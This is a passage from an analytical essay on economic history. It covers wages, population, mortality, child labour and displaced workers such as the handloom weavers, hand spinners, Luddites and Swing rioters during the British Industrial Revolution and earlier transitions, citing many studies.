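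The economic historian Gregory Clark is the leading optimist. Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, used building workers' wages and found no trend before 1800 and growth afterwards. He found more growth than Feinstein did, mainly because he adjusted wages with a different index of consumer prices. Allen, in *Pessimism preserved*, compared the two indexes item by item and judged some of Clark's changes improvements and many others mistakes. A new index that combined the best parts of both was much closer to Feinstein's. Allen also reran his model with Clark's wages and still found a pause, though a milder one.

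Clark's stronger claim, that workers were the main winners, also requires output to have grown slowly. He estimated that output per person rose by only 29% between 1760 and 1860, compared with 73% in Crafts's earlier work. His estimate depends on national income in 1801 having been much higher than the tax returns suggest, a gap he attributes to tax evasion. Allen replies that Clark estimated rents from newly let charity property. When prices are rising, as they were during the Napoleonic Wars, new tenants pay more than existing ones, so this method overstates national income at the start of the period. Three estimates made at the time put national income between £204 million and £243 million, and the conventional modern figure is £232 million.

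Most long-run wage series record a day's pay, and historians turn it into annual income by assuming that people worked about 250 days a year. In *Unreal wages?* (2018), Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf instead collected 6,800 payments to English workers hired by the year and added an estimate of the value of their board and lodging. Comparing these annual earnings with day rates gives the length of the working year. If a farm servant's pay and keep were worth 300 shillings a year and day labourers earned one shilling a day, a day labourer had to work 300 days to earn as much.

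By this method, the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution, so annual incomes rose while day wages stayed flat. Labour's share of income fell from a peak of over 80% in the late sixteenth century to less than 60% in early industrialisation, then recovered to 65%.

The method assumes that workers moved freely between annual and daily jobs, which would have kept the two kinds of pay in line. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer this series to Feinstein's, which already measures earnings rather than day rates. If Humphries and Weisdorf are right, though, the higher incomes improved workers' lives less than they suggest. A labourer whose daily pay stays the same but who works 300 days a year instead of 250 earns 20% more only by giving up fifty days of rest. Some of the growth in output per worker would also have come from longer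 work, as Allen acknowledges.

### Population growth

Britain's population grew by about 0.4% a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.1% a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts cites estimates that the pre-industrial economy could absorb population growth of just under 0.5% a year without wages falling. By 1820 there were about 35% more people than that pace would have produced. In the pre-industrial economy, each extra 1% of population cut wages by about 0.7%, so wages would have fallen by about 25%, but they rose by nearly 12%.

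Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, estimated the links between population, births, deaths and wages in England from 1570 to 1850. They found that the fastest population growth possible without wages falling rose from 0.4% a year before 1760 to 1.5% afterwards. But population growth also sped up because people were marrying younger and fewer were dying of typhus and smallpox, partly because of vaccination. In their model, without these changes, wages would have grown by 1.15% a year between 1780 and 1840 instead of the actual 0.15%. Over those sixty years, they would have nearly doubled instead of rising by 9%.

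When Crafts and Mills combined the later population growth with the pre-industrial limit in the model, wages in 1840 came out at 12% of their 1780 level. They do not consider this realistic, because starvation and delayed marriage would have checked population growth long before wages fell that far. They also warn that the model leaves out any effect of population on invention. Their calculation takes the rise in population as given, as does Mokyr's estimate of British incomes without industry, but industrial jobs may have encouraged that rise.

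Even so, Allen and Crafts come closest to agreeing on the role of population, since wages also keep pace with output in Allen's model when the population stays constant. They draw different conclusions from this, and Crafts considers slow wage growth a good result in the circumstances. The comparison with a famine that did not happen was little comfort to workers at the time, but it matters for judging the effects of the machines.

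### War, harvests and the Corn Laws

Britain was at war with France almost continuously from 1793 to 1815. Wheat cost about 43 shillings a quarter (roughly 220 kg) in 1792 and averaged about 126 shillings in 1812, after poor harvests and disruptions to trade. The Corn Law of 1815 then kept out foreign wheat until the domestic price reached 80 shillings. Joel Mokyr and Eugene Savin (1976) blamed war and bad harvests for much of the stagnation in wages, and Jeffrey Williamson (1990) studied how far the Corn Laws held wages down until their repeal in 1846.

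Allen suggests that war and tariffs were side issues, because the model reproduces the wage stagnation without them. This is not a strong argument, because Allen fitted the model to the income shares of 1770 and 1860 and to the actual growth of output, which already include any effects of war and tariffs.

The gap between Crafts's two wage series gives a rough idea of how much prices mattered. Between 1800 and 1830, product wages rose by 19% and consumption earnings by less than 5%. Both series use the same money wages, so the whole difference comes from the things workers bought becoming more expensive relative to the things the country made. This was partly because food was expensive and partly because cotton goods became cheaper, so war, harvests and tariffs can explain only some of the gap.

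The war with France cannot be the whole explanation, because wages fell furthest behind output between 1820 and 1840, after it had ended. In the 1840s consumption earnings rose by 17% and output per worker by only 7%. The repeal of the Corn Laws could explain this, but so could Allen's account, in which years of investment, including a great deal of railway building, had by then caught up with the new technology.

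War may also have held wages back through Allen's mechanism, a shortage of capital. Williamson argued in a 1984 article that the government's huge wartime borrowing took savings that would otherwise have paid for factories and houses. Other historians doubt that the effect was large. If it was, some of that shortage came from the war rather than the machines.

### Prussia

Wage growth also varied by region. Crafts and Mills point out that the slow average rise in British wages combined stagnation in the south of England with significant growth in the north, where most of the new industry was. If machines had kept wages down, the opposite pattern would have been more likely.

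Ann-Kristin Becker and Erik Hornung's *Industrialization and the Return to Labor* (2025) tests this in Prussia, the largest German state. Becker and Hornung collected the average daily wages that 667 state forests paid unskilled seasonal workers between 1800 and 1879. These men moved easily between forests, farms, mines and factories, and their pay in the late 1870s closely matched that of ordinary day labourers in 1883. The researchers compared wages in forests near coal-bearing rock with wages in forests further away. They used the rock rather than the mines because owners might have opened mines where labour was already cheap.

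Before 1850, when Prussia had little heavy industry, distance from coal made no difference to wages. Afterwards, wages within 30 km of coal rose by about 11% relative to wages elsewhere, and the advantage kept growing until 1914. Neighbouring areas did not lose out. More than 3,000 household budgets from 1859 to 1914 show that workers with little training gained most from being near coal, and that highly skilled workers gained almost nothing. Becker and Hornung attribute most of the effect to steam engines and growing demand for low-skilled labour. They also cite a French study by Ridolfi, Salvo and Weisdorf (2022), which found that adopting steam engines raised employment, men's wages and the labour share.

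Adjusted for local prices, Prussian wages were largely flat until the 1860s, much as British wages had been earlier. Most of that stagnation came before industry took off, so Prussian factories cannot have caused it. A long wage stall is therefore not by itself evidence that machines are taking workers' income. The Prussian evidence does not refute Allen, because Becker and Hornung measure differences between regions and do not estimate the labour share, and because Prussia industrialised with technology that British firms had already spent decades improving.

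The benefits of steam power for a region may last a very long time. Becker, Dustmann and Ku (2026), in *The Virtuous Cycle Between Skills and Technology*, linked Prussian records of steam engines in 1875 to German wages between 1975 and 2019. According to RFBerlin's summary of the study, *From Steam Power to Artificial Intelligence*, average wages are now 4.59% higher in the tenth of regions that had the most engines per worker than in regions that had an average number. Productive firms and a more skilled workforce explain most of the difference. The workers who earn these higher wages were born several generations after the engines arrived, so the difference doesn't show what the first people to work with the engines gained or lost.

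## Health, length of life and child labour in past transitions

Wage figures cover only people who are alive and earning, so they don't reflect child deaths. By this measure, a labourer who moves to a city for higher pay is better off even if the move shortens his life by ten years. Figures for 1842 on The Peel Web, a history website, put the average age at death of labourers at 17 in Manchester and 39 in rural Rutland. Manchester's gentlemen and professional people averaged 38, a year less than the Rutland labourers.

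These averages include children, and a fast-growing town with many small children has a low average age at death even when its death rates are ordinary. The averages therefore exaggerate the gap between town and country, but the gap is still large by better measures. The economist Richard Easterlin, in *How Beneficent is the Market?*, puts life expectancy in nineteenth-century towns about ten years below that in the countryside before conditions began to improve.

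### The first farmers

No wage figures exist for the adoption of farming, so archaeologists rely on bones and teeth. Illness or hunger in childhood can leave small holes in the skull and eye sockets, and grooves in the enamel of teeth that were still forming. Early farmers tend to have more of these marks than the foragers before them.

Early farmers also tended to be shorter than hunter-gatherers. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a review that found declining height in 14 analyses, from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. In some regions height stayed the same or rose, and some of these exceptions involved wet-rice farming. In studies of western Europe and the eastern Mediterranean, the first farmers were about 10 cm shorter than earlier hunter-gatherers.

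A fall in height does not necessarily mean worse health, because genes explain about 80% of the variation in height within many modern populations. Farming reached much of Europe with migrants whose ancestors came from what is now Turkey, and they may have inherited a shorter height. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* used ancient DNA to estimate the height predicted by people's genes and found that it dropped sharply in Europe when farming arrived.

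Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effects of inheritance and childhood conditions on height. For 167 Europeans who lived between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago, they compared height estimated from the long bones with height predicted from DNA. Relative to earlier foragers, people of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were on average 3.82 cm shorter than predicted. Compared with the Neolithic, the shortfall was 1.95 cm smaller in the Copper Age, 2.70 cm smaller in the Bronze Age and 3.27 cm smaller in the Iron Age.

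The result is suggestive but not firm. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap as large as 3.82 cm about 4% of the time. When the researchers also adjusted for each person's overall ancestry, the gap fell to 2.82 cm, which chance would match or exceed 12% of the time. In an earlier draft, which used 160 skeletons, Marciniak and colleagues reported that the genetic scores explained only about 4% of the variation in height, so adjusting for those scores can have removed only part of the influence of genes. Only 24 of those 160 people lived before farming.

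Larger samples of bones without DNA data show a similar pattern. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured the bones of 407 adults from central and south-east Europe and found impaired growth among early farmers, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. Harder childhoods probably made the first European farmers shorter, though by much less than 10 cm.

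The marks on bones and teeth are harder to interpret, because more marks can mean that more people survived illness. In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), the anthropologist James Wood and colleagues pointed out that a frail child who dies in the first week of a fever leaves an unmarked skeleton, while a tougher child who survives it carries the marks for life.

### Why the population grew anyway

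*Evolution of Lactase Persistence* gives the usual explanation for the fall in height. Although their numbers grew, early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, faced a greater risk of famine when crops failed, and lived in permanent villages, where infections spread more easily.

Populations could grow because women had children closer together. Suppose a forager has five children and 40% survive to adulthood. Two survive, so the population stays the same size. If a farmer has six children and only 35% survive, 2.1 reach adulthood. Each child is more likely to die, but the population grows by 5% a generation and more than doubles in four centuries.

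*Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies and shorter gaps between births. It suggests that women's bodies may have diverted energy from growth to reproduction, so small size may partly reflect more pregnancies rather than more illness.

Farming greatly increased total output because the same land could feed many more people, but the average person may have been worse off for thousands of years. Populations fed on grain soon grew too large to return to foraging.

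### Life expectancy in industrial cities

The best-known estimates of life expectancy in industrial Britain come from Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney. *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* (1998) puts life expectancy at birth in towns of more than 100,000 people at only 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, compared with about 41 in England and Wales as a whole. Szreter and Mooney argued that life expectancy in these towns had fallen since the 1820s, as Szreter's theory of disruption, deprivation, disease and death would predict.

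A life expectancy of 30 was low mainly because so many children died, not because adults usually died at 30. In Liverpool between 1838 and 1844, 236 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday, and 301 of every 1,000 children who reached that age died before their fifth. At those rates, nearly half of all children died before they were five.

In *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, Davenport (2020) disputes that life expectancy was unusually low in the 1830s and 1840s. Szreter and Mooney based their estimate for the 1830s only on burial records in Glasgow. They based their estimate for the 1840s on Liverpool deaths in 1841 alone and on the most urban parts of Manchester. Davenport recalculated life expectancy from seven years of deaths, using the same districts they had used for later decades. The first row of the table contains Davenport's estimates, and the other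 rows contain Szreter and Mooney's.

| Years | Liverpool | Manchester | Bristol | Birmingham | Average of seven large towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1838–44 | 27 | 28 | 33 | 36 | 33 |
| 1851–60 | 27 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 33 |
| 1861–70 | 25 | 29 | 36 | 35 | 33 |
| 1871–80 | 28 | 32 | 37 | 37 | 35 |
| 1881–90 | 29 | 35 | 39 | 39 | 37 |
| 1891–1900 | 30 | 36 | 43 | 38 | 39 |

On these figures, life expectancy in big cities was flat from the late 1830s to the 1860s, at about eight years below the national average, and then rose.

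Davenport accepts that deaths among young children increased in the 1830s, but finds that they increased in the countryside too. In eight English parishes and the districts around them, deaths between the ages of one and five rose from about 76 per 1,000 in 1825–37 to 96 in 1838–44. One of the sharpest rises was in Morchard Bishop, an isolated farming parish in Devon. Young children's death rates also rose in rural Scandinavia, and in Stockholm, whose economy and population had barely grown. Davenport therefore blames much of the increase on a deadlier form of scarlet fever.

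Szreter and Mooney (2020), in *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends*, reply that the timing is wrong, because the disease had little recorded effect before the 1840s and caused the most deaths in the 1850s. Davenport's own figures partly support them. Scarlet fever caused 7% to 9% of deaths at ages one to four in Manchester, Glasgow and Perth around the late 1830s, and 13% to 15% nationally between 1851 and 1880. If its share in the eight parishes was similar to that in the three towns, it accounted for at most about 8 of the 20 extra deaths per 1,000. Davenport maintained the argument in a rejoinder, *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*. Even if scarlet fever explains only part of the increase, the rural deaths count against blaming industrial towns for all of it.

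Older cities had been even deadlier than industrial ones. In mid-eighteenth-century London, 30 to 40 percent of babies died in their first year, and life expectancy was 18 to 22 years by one estimate. By 1850, infant death rates in Liverpool and Manchester were no higher than those of small market towns a century earlier. Smallpox vaccination explains part of the improvement. Industrial cities were still much less healthy than the villages that many of their residents had left.

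### Water, sewers and local government

Both sides agree that lasting improvement in the cities began in the 1870s, about when towns began to spend heavily on sanitation. *Sanitary investment and the decline of urban mortality in England and Wales*, which covers loans for public works from 1817 to 1914, broadly confirms this timing.

Edwin Chadwick, the civil servant behind the Public Health Act of 1848, wrongly believed that the smell of rotting matter caused disease, but his remedy of piped water, clean streets and underground sewers would still have worked. By 1854 a campaign for local self-government had driven him out of office. Liverpool had acted on its own, and *History Matters* recounts that the first British public health team started work there in January 1847. Life expectancy in the city was nonetheless lower in the 1860s than in the 1850s.

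Much more changed once voters supported large-scale borrowing. Szreter describes how, from the 1860s, Birmingham and Glasgow competed to improve their services. Birmingham's council borrowed to buy out local monopolies and spent the profits on health and social services. By 1905 local government in Britain was spending more than central government, though only briefly.

Chapman (2017), in *The contribution of infrastructure investment to Britain's urban mortality decline 1861–1900*, estimated how many lives spending on public works saved. Towns had paid for nearly all of these works by borrowing, so Chapman compared the debts of about 900 towns with local death rates. Hull and Sunderland had similar life expectancy in the 1860s. In the 1890s Hull was spending about £6.60 per person a year on sanitation and Sunderland £3.20, and people in Hull were living about three years longer.

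The least healthy towns had the most reason to build sewers, so a simple comparison of all the towns makes sewers look useless or even harmful. Chapman instead tracked changes within each town, allowing for national trends, and found that public works explained 22% to 25% of the fall in death rates between 1861 and 1900. A second method, which predicted each town's public works from what it had built in the previous decade, raised the estimate to between 54% and 60%. That method assumes that earlier investment affected deaths only through later investment, which is questionable because a town that built sewers early may also have had better doctors or housing rules.

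Thomas McKeown, a professor of social medicine, offered the main rival explanation in 1976, arguing that better food caused most of the fall in deaths. His evidence was that most of the fall was in deaths from airborne diseases, which sewers do not stop directly. Chapman finds that public works explain roughly all of the fall in deaths from waterborne diseases, but also up to 30% of the fall in deaths from airborne ones. Less crowding and fewer bouts of diarrhoea may have helped people resist other infections.

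*New perspectives on the contribution of sanitary investments to mortality decline* improves on the debt figures by measuring the value of the sewers and waterworks themselves. It links sewers to lower death rates after 1880, though the effect varied with how much a town had also invested in water. Water spending was associated with fewer infant and child deaths between 1845 and 1884, but its later effect was much smaller and less certain. Such estimates depend on accurate records. According to a Cato Institute article, 79 of the 410 infant death counts in Cutler and Miller's American study of clean water were wrong, and correcting them cut the estimated benefit of water filtration for infants by two thirds.

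Babies gained least from the improvements in Britain. In Birmingham, deaths between the ages of one and five fell from 191 per 1,000 in 1838–44 to 135 in the 1890s, while the infant death rate rose from 187 to 200. Diarrhoea continued to kill many babies in hot summers. *Infant mortality and social causality* (Nosrati, Kelly and Szreter, 2024) describes how Arthur Newsholme, a senior government medical officer, was still trying in the early twentieth century to explain why infant death rates in industrial towns were high and uneven.

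### Did people get shorter?

Historians also use adult height, which armies and prisons recorded, as evidence of childhood conditions in industrial countries. Stephen Nicholas and Richard Steckel (1991) found that, among English convicts transported to Australia, height fell for those born after 1780. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory reported in *Height, Health and History* (1990) that British recruits born around the middle of the nineteenth century were shorter than those born a generation earlier. In the United States, white men born around 1860 are usually estimated to have been about 1.25 inches (3.2 cm) shorter than those born in the early 1830s, although income per head had grown quickly. Possible reasons include higher food prices, harder work and the spread of disease along new transport routes.

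Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, object that the recruits were volunteers. Suppose half of a country's men are 176 cm tall and half are 168 cm, and the army at first attracts both equally. Its average recruit is 172 cm tall. If growth then creates better civilian jobs, and the taller, healthier men take more of them, tall men may fall to 35% of recruits. The average recruit is now 170.8 cm tall, although the heights of the country's men have not changed. Prisoners' heights present the same problem, because a person's prospects in honest work affect who turns to crime.

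Bodenhorn and colleagues point out that the fall in height is much less common in countries that measured nearly all young men for compulsory military service, such as France, Italy and the Netherlands. They also collected 21 samples covering more than 230,000 North Americans. The change in height between the first and last birth years ranged from a fall of 1.68% among white male prisoners to a rise of 2% among white female prisoners. The average change, weighted by sample size, was a fall of only about 0.2 cm.

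That average is less reassuring than it looks because most of the samples are of soldiers, prisoners and students, the kinds of sample that Bodenhorn and colleagues consider unreliable. The comparison with conscripts is stronger evidence, but most of those countries industrialised later or more slowly than Britain, which could also explain why their heights did not fall.

*Sample-Selection Bias and Height Trends in the Nineteenth-Century United States* (Zimran, 2018) tested how far the fall in height seen in army records reflected who chose to enlist. Zimran linked the army records of white men born between 1832 and 1860 to their families' census records, then compared them with a random sample of men from the same generation. To separate the decision to enlist from height, Zimran used each county's vote for Abraham Lincoln in 1860, which should have affected men's willingness to join the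 Union Army but not how tall they were. Average height fell by 1.29 inches before correcting for who enlisted and by 0.64 inches (about 1.6 cm) after.

About half of the decline in American heights seems to come from changes in who joined the army, and about half remains after correcting for this. The estimate assumes that the Lincoln vote had no link to height once the model accounts for other differences between places, which is plausible but impossible to prove. Death records, which do not depend on who volunteered, also count against a purely statistical explanation. Davenport notes that death rates rose in New York, Boston, New Orleans and Philadelphia in the second quarter of the century. No equally thorough correction exists for Britain, so the evidence on height there adds little to the evidence on deaths.

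### Children at work

Official records contain little information about child labour before the 1830s, so for *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010), the economic historian Jane Humphries collected more than 600 autobiographies by working-class men born between the seventeenth century and the 1870s. She recorded when each boy started work, what he did, how much schooling he had and what became of his father.

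The average age at starting work fell by more than a year, to about ten, among men born from the 1790s to the middle of the nineteenth century, and then rose again. The boys worked on farms and in small workshops as well as in mills and mines, so child labour increased well beyond the new factories. Humphries argues that machines and a finer division of labour made children more useful to employers, while many families had a lot of children and a father whose earnings were low or unreliable. Boys whose fathers had died or left home usually started earlier.

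Men who wrote their life stories were not typical, since many had risen through chapels, trade unions or politics, and boys whom work had killed or worn out early wrote nothing. The collection also leaves out girls. The 1851 census is a useful check. It lists occupations for about 37% of boys and 20% of girls aged 10 to 14. It records very few working children under ten, but census-takers often missed work children did at home.

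Child labour existed before factories. In 1697 the philosopher John Locke proposed that poor children attend "working schools" from the age of three, where they would spin wool to pay for their keep. In the 1720s Daniel Defoe praised cloth-making districts where children of four or five could earn their own living. The economist Clark Nardinelli argued in *Child Labor and the Industrial Revolution* (1990) that factories mostly moved existing child labour into a new setting, often for better pay, and that rising family incomes did more than laws to end it.

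The kind of work children did changed most. A child who spun at home could stop when the wool ran out, but a child in a mill often worked twelve or more hours a day, six days a week, at the speed of the machine. Early water-powered mills stood in remote valleys where few families lived, so their owners took orphans and poor children from town parishes, sometimes hundreds of miles away. The parish bound these children to the mill until adulthood, and many received only food, clothing and a bed. These children were plainly coerced, and higher family income was no remedy for them.

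The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those aged nine to twelve to 48 hours a week. The government appointed only four inspectors to enforce it, and most working children were in jobs that the Act did not cover. Compulsory schooling, which applied throughout England and Wales from 1880, reached many more of them. Children already worked before industrialisation, but for about two generations it made them start younger and made their work harsher. Humphries's evidence on fathers and family size suggests that rapid population growth would have pushed some children into work even without machines.

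### Machines, crowding and missing public services

Farming itself caused most of the harm to the first farmers' health. Grain made up too much of their diet, and living in settled villages spread infection. Nobody knew enough about disease or nutrition to prevent this.

The machines of the Industrial Revolution killed some people directly, through mine explosions, accidents and dust, but crowding killed far more. In England and Wales in the 1860s, the more densely populated a place was, the higher the death rate among children aged one to four. The historical demographer Robert Woods argued that much of this was unavoidable, because large towns always had enough children who had not yet caught measles and similar diseases to keep epidemics going. National life expectancy could also stagnate because people moved to towns. If life expectancy is 45 in the countryside and 33 in towns, and the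 share of people in towns doubles from 20% to 40%, the national average falls from about 42.6 to 40.2 although neither place has become less healthy.

Crowding cannot be the whole explanation, because British cities remained crowded while the gap with the countryside closed. Town dwellers caught up with country people in the 1930s and then overtook them. National income was not the deciding factor either. Easterlin dates the rapid rise in life expectancy to about 1871 in England and Wales and 1875 in Sweden, although economic growth took off about 75 years apart in the two countries. He concludes that new methods of controlling disease made the difference, and that governments rather than markets did most to spread them.

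Chapman's estimates allow a rough calculation of how many deaths earlier public works could have prevented. The British death rate fell by about 4 per 1,000 between 1851 and 1900. If the fall was the same in the towns of England and Wales, where about 9 million people lived in 1851, and public works explain between 22% and 60% of it, then the waterworks, sewers and paved streets of 1900 would have prevented roughly 8,000 to 22,000 deaths a year in the towns of 1851. Few of those works depended on a new invention. London began building its main sewers in 1859, more than a decade before most other large towns started to spend heavily on theirs.

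## Displaced workers, unrest and harm done overseas

Britain's cotton handloom weavers made up only about 4% of its workers in 1820, so their ruin hardly shows in the national averages. The women who had lost work as hand spinners are mostly missing from wage statistics. British averages also leave out the enslaved people who grew the cotton, and the Indian spinners and weavers who lost customers to the mills.

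### The handloom weavers

Machines at first made handloom weavers prosperous, and later ruined them. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours in the early 1700s and only 300 on the best machines by about 1795. Mills turned out more yarn than the existing weavers could use, so merchants paid well for weaving. Anyone could learn the trade quickly and work at home on a cheap loom. The number of cotton handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 184,000 in 1806. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

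The table shows what happened next. There were 12 pence in a shilling, and the factory figures include spinners as well as weavers.

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers' weekly pay | 240 pence | 99 pence |
| Cotton factory workers' weekly pay | 121 pence | 124 pence |
| Average for both groups | 200 pence | 108 pence |
| Number of handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
| Number of cotton factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |

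In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about twice as much as a factory worker, but by 1820 the weaver earned about 20% less. Acemoglu and Johnson put the gap at more than 25%, but by their own figures that is how much more the factory worker earned than the weaver. Average pay in Britain's fast-growing cotton industry nearly halved, although factory pay hardly changed.

Weavers' pay, adjusted for prices, fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, to about a quarter of its level in the best years. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a weaver's earnings could buy, and averaged the amounts. The average fell from 281 pounds of food a week in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25. Weavers were petitioning for help at the time and had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline.

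The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame, cannot explain the whole fall in weaving rates. Rates had been dropping since about 1800, but Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Even if each one did the work of three handlooms by 1820, together they would have replaced only about 42,000 weavers. Much of the early decline came from overcrowding in the trade. The boom had drawn in thousands of newcomers, and discharged soldiers and Irish migrants joined them after 1815. As rates fell, weavers worked longer hours to make up the difference, which put still more cloth on the market.

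Power looms then made recovery impossible. By the mid-1820s, one power loom could do the work of up to seven and a half handlooms, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 of them. Handloom weavers' weekly pay had fallen to 75 pence by 1830.

### Why the weavers stayed

Despite this, handloom weavers outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833, according to *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's summary of the same research. Most weavers had no better option. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and factory owners preferred to hire women and children, who cost less and were easier to discipline. No other industry in Lancashire was growing quickly. Enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had made it harder to return to the countryside. Mill owners also reportedly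 agreed not to hire people who had left another local employer.

Some weavers also disliked the factory. The historian E. P. Thompson described how the whole family worked around the loom at home, ate when it chose, and could talk or sing while working. A mill hand worked fixed hours under an overseer, in a building that many people associated with workhouse children. Another historian, David Landes, attributed the trade's slow decline partly to the weavers' "obstinacy and tenacity".

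Factory employment grew quickly in the 1820s, yet there were still about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1831. This suggests that a shortage of factory jobs does not fully explain why so many weavers stayed in the trade. But the new jobs went largely to women and young people, including weavers' own children, and a man who had taken up the loom at 20 in 1800 was 50 by 1830. The trade shrank mainly because young people stopped entering it, and by the middle of the century only about 40,000 handloom weavers remained.

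The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying that it could do so. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' distress changed his mind. They have no direct proof, but Ricardo had joined Parliament's committee on poor relief in 1819, when weavers' protests were at their height.

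### The hand spinners

The spinning machines that briefly enriched weavers put far more people out of work. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that hand spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of the British population. Nearly all were women, and the rest were mostly children. Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, put the figure at up to 20% of women and children.

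Most hand spinners worked part-time, between harvests and housework, which is one reason historians long overlooked them. Humphries and Schneider found in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* that spinning paid poorly, which is evidence against Robert Allen's argument that high British wages gave inventors a reason to mechanise it. Though poorly paid, spinning brought in money in winter, when farms had little work for women.

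Few hand spinners followed their work into the mills, although pay there in the 1790s was about twice what hand spinning had usually brought in. *Stranded spinsters* (Humphries and Schneider, 2018) explains why. Hand spinners lived all over Britain, but the mills were built first beside remote rivers and later in a few northern towns. A farm labourer's wife in Suffolk could not move to Lancashire without her husband, and the early mills had few jobs for men. There were also too few jobs overall. In 1851 factory spinning employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

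Britain kept no unemployment statistics, so Schneider compared surveys of local conditions. Around 1770 the writer Arthur Young found work for women almost everywhere he went, and spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834 the government asked parishes about women's work, and 1,563 replied. Women had little or only irregular work in 34% of them, and none in 14%. Of the places Schneider traced through both surveys, more than 40% had reported spinning around 1770, and none did in the 1830s.

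Weaving is unlikely to have absorbed the displaced spinners, although economists of the time believed it had and Acemoglu and Johnson largely accept this. Cotton employed about 366,000 people in 1820, at home and in factories, only about half as many as had spun by hand around 1770. Weaving helped families in Lancashire far more than it helped women in the south and east.

The 1834 replies are imperfect evidence because the parish officials who wrote them were explaining why poor relief cost so much, and because population growth and falling demand for women's farm work had also made jobs scarce. Few women who had spun in the 1770s were still looking for work sixty years later, so the survey mainly describes the prospects of their daughters and granddaughters. Humphries and Schneider argue that the loss of spinning work made many women dependent on husbands whose wages could not yet support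 a family, and pushed households onto poor relief. Parliament investigated the spinners' distress in Lancashire in 1780 and did nothing.

### The Luddites

Workers smashed spinning machines in the 1770s, but those protests soon died out. The most famous machine-breakers, the Luddites, were active mainly between 1811 and 1816. They signed their threats with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd.

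The Luddites' grievances differed by region. In Nottinghamshire, knitters broke stocking frames, which their trade had used for two centuries. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods and who hired people without a proper apprenticeship. In Yorkshire, skilled men called croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked the shearing frames that were taking over their work. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills with power looms and also rioted over the price of food.

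Luddite attacks on machinery peaked in 1811–12, when war had closed export markets and poor harvests had made bread expensive. This suggests hunger and lost trade largely determined when people rioted, even where machines were the target. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot" in *The Machine Breakers* (1952). Trade unions were illegal, so workers put pressure on employers by destroying their property, and some Nottinghamshire employers raised pay for a time.

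The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected districts and in 1812 made frame-breaking punishable by death. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. The croppers' trade disappeared over the following decades.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Farming provides much better evidence on whether a machine caused unrest. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine did the same work with about a fifth of the labour. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began breaking the machines, and unrest spread across 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on officials. Many of the threatening letters sent to farmers were signed "Captain Swing".

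Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how far threshing machines caused the riots. They located machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and official farming surveys, then compared these locations with those of the riots across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others. After they adjusted for population density, the share of farm workers and other differences, each extra machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, slightly more than the average parish had in total.

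That comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, and some unknown feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which affected where farmers used the machines but had no other reason to affect riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, when the machines were less common, heavy soil made no difference to unrest.

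Using only the differences in machine use that soil explains, the study estimates that one extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots. That number is too high to be taken literally. At that rate, the roughly 600 machines the study recorded would have caused more than 3,800 riots, but its data contain only about 3,000. The most likely explanation is that many machines went unrecorded and the estimate attributes their effects to the recorded ones. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of these. If the records missed machines at that rate everywhere, each actual machine would have led to about 0.7 more riots, which is still a large effect.

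The study supports the view that the machines caused unrest, but they were not the only cause. About nine in ten of the parishes that rioted had no recorded machine, though many probably had an unrecorded one. The harvest of 1830 was poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived. Wheat-growing districts may also have had problems of their own that the available data do not capture.

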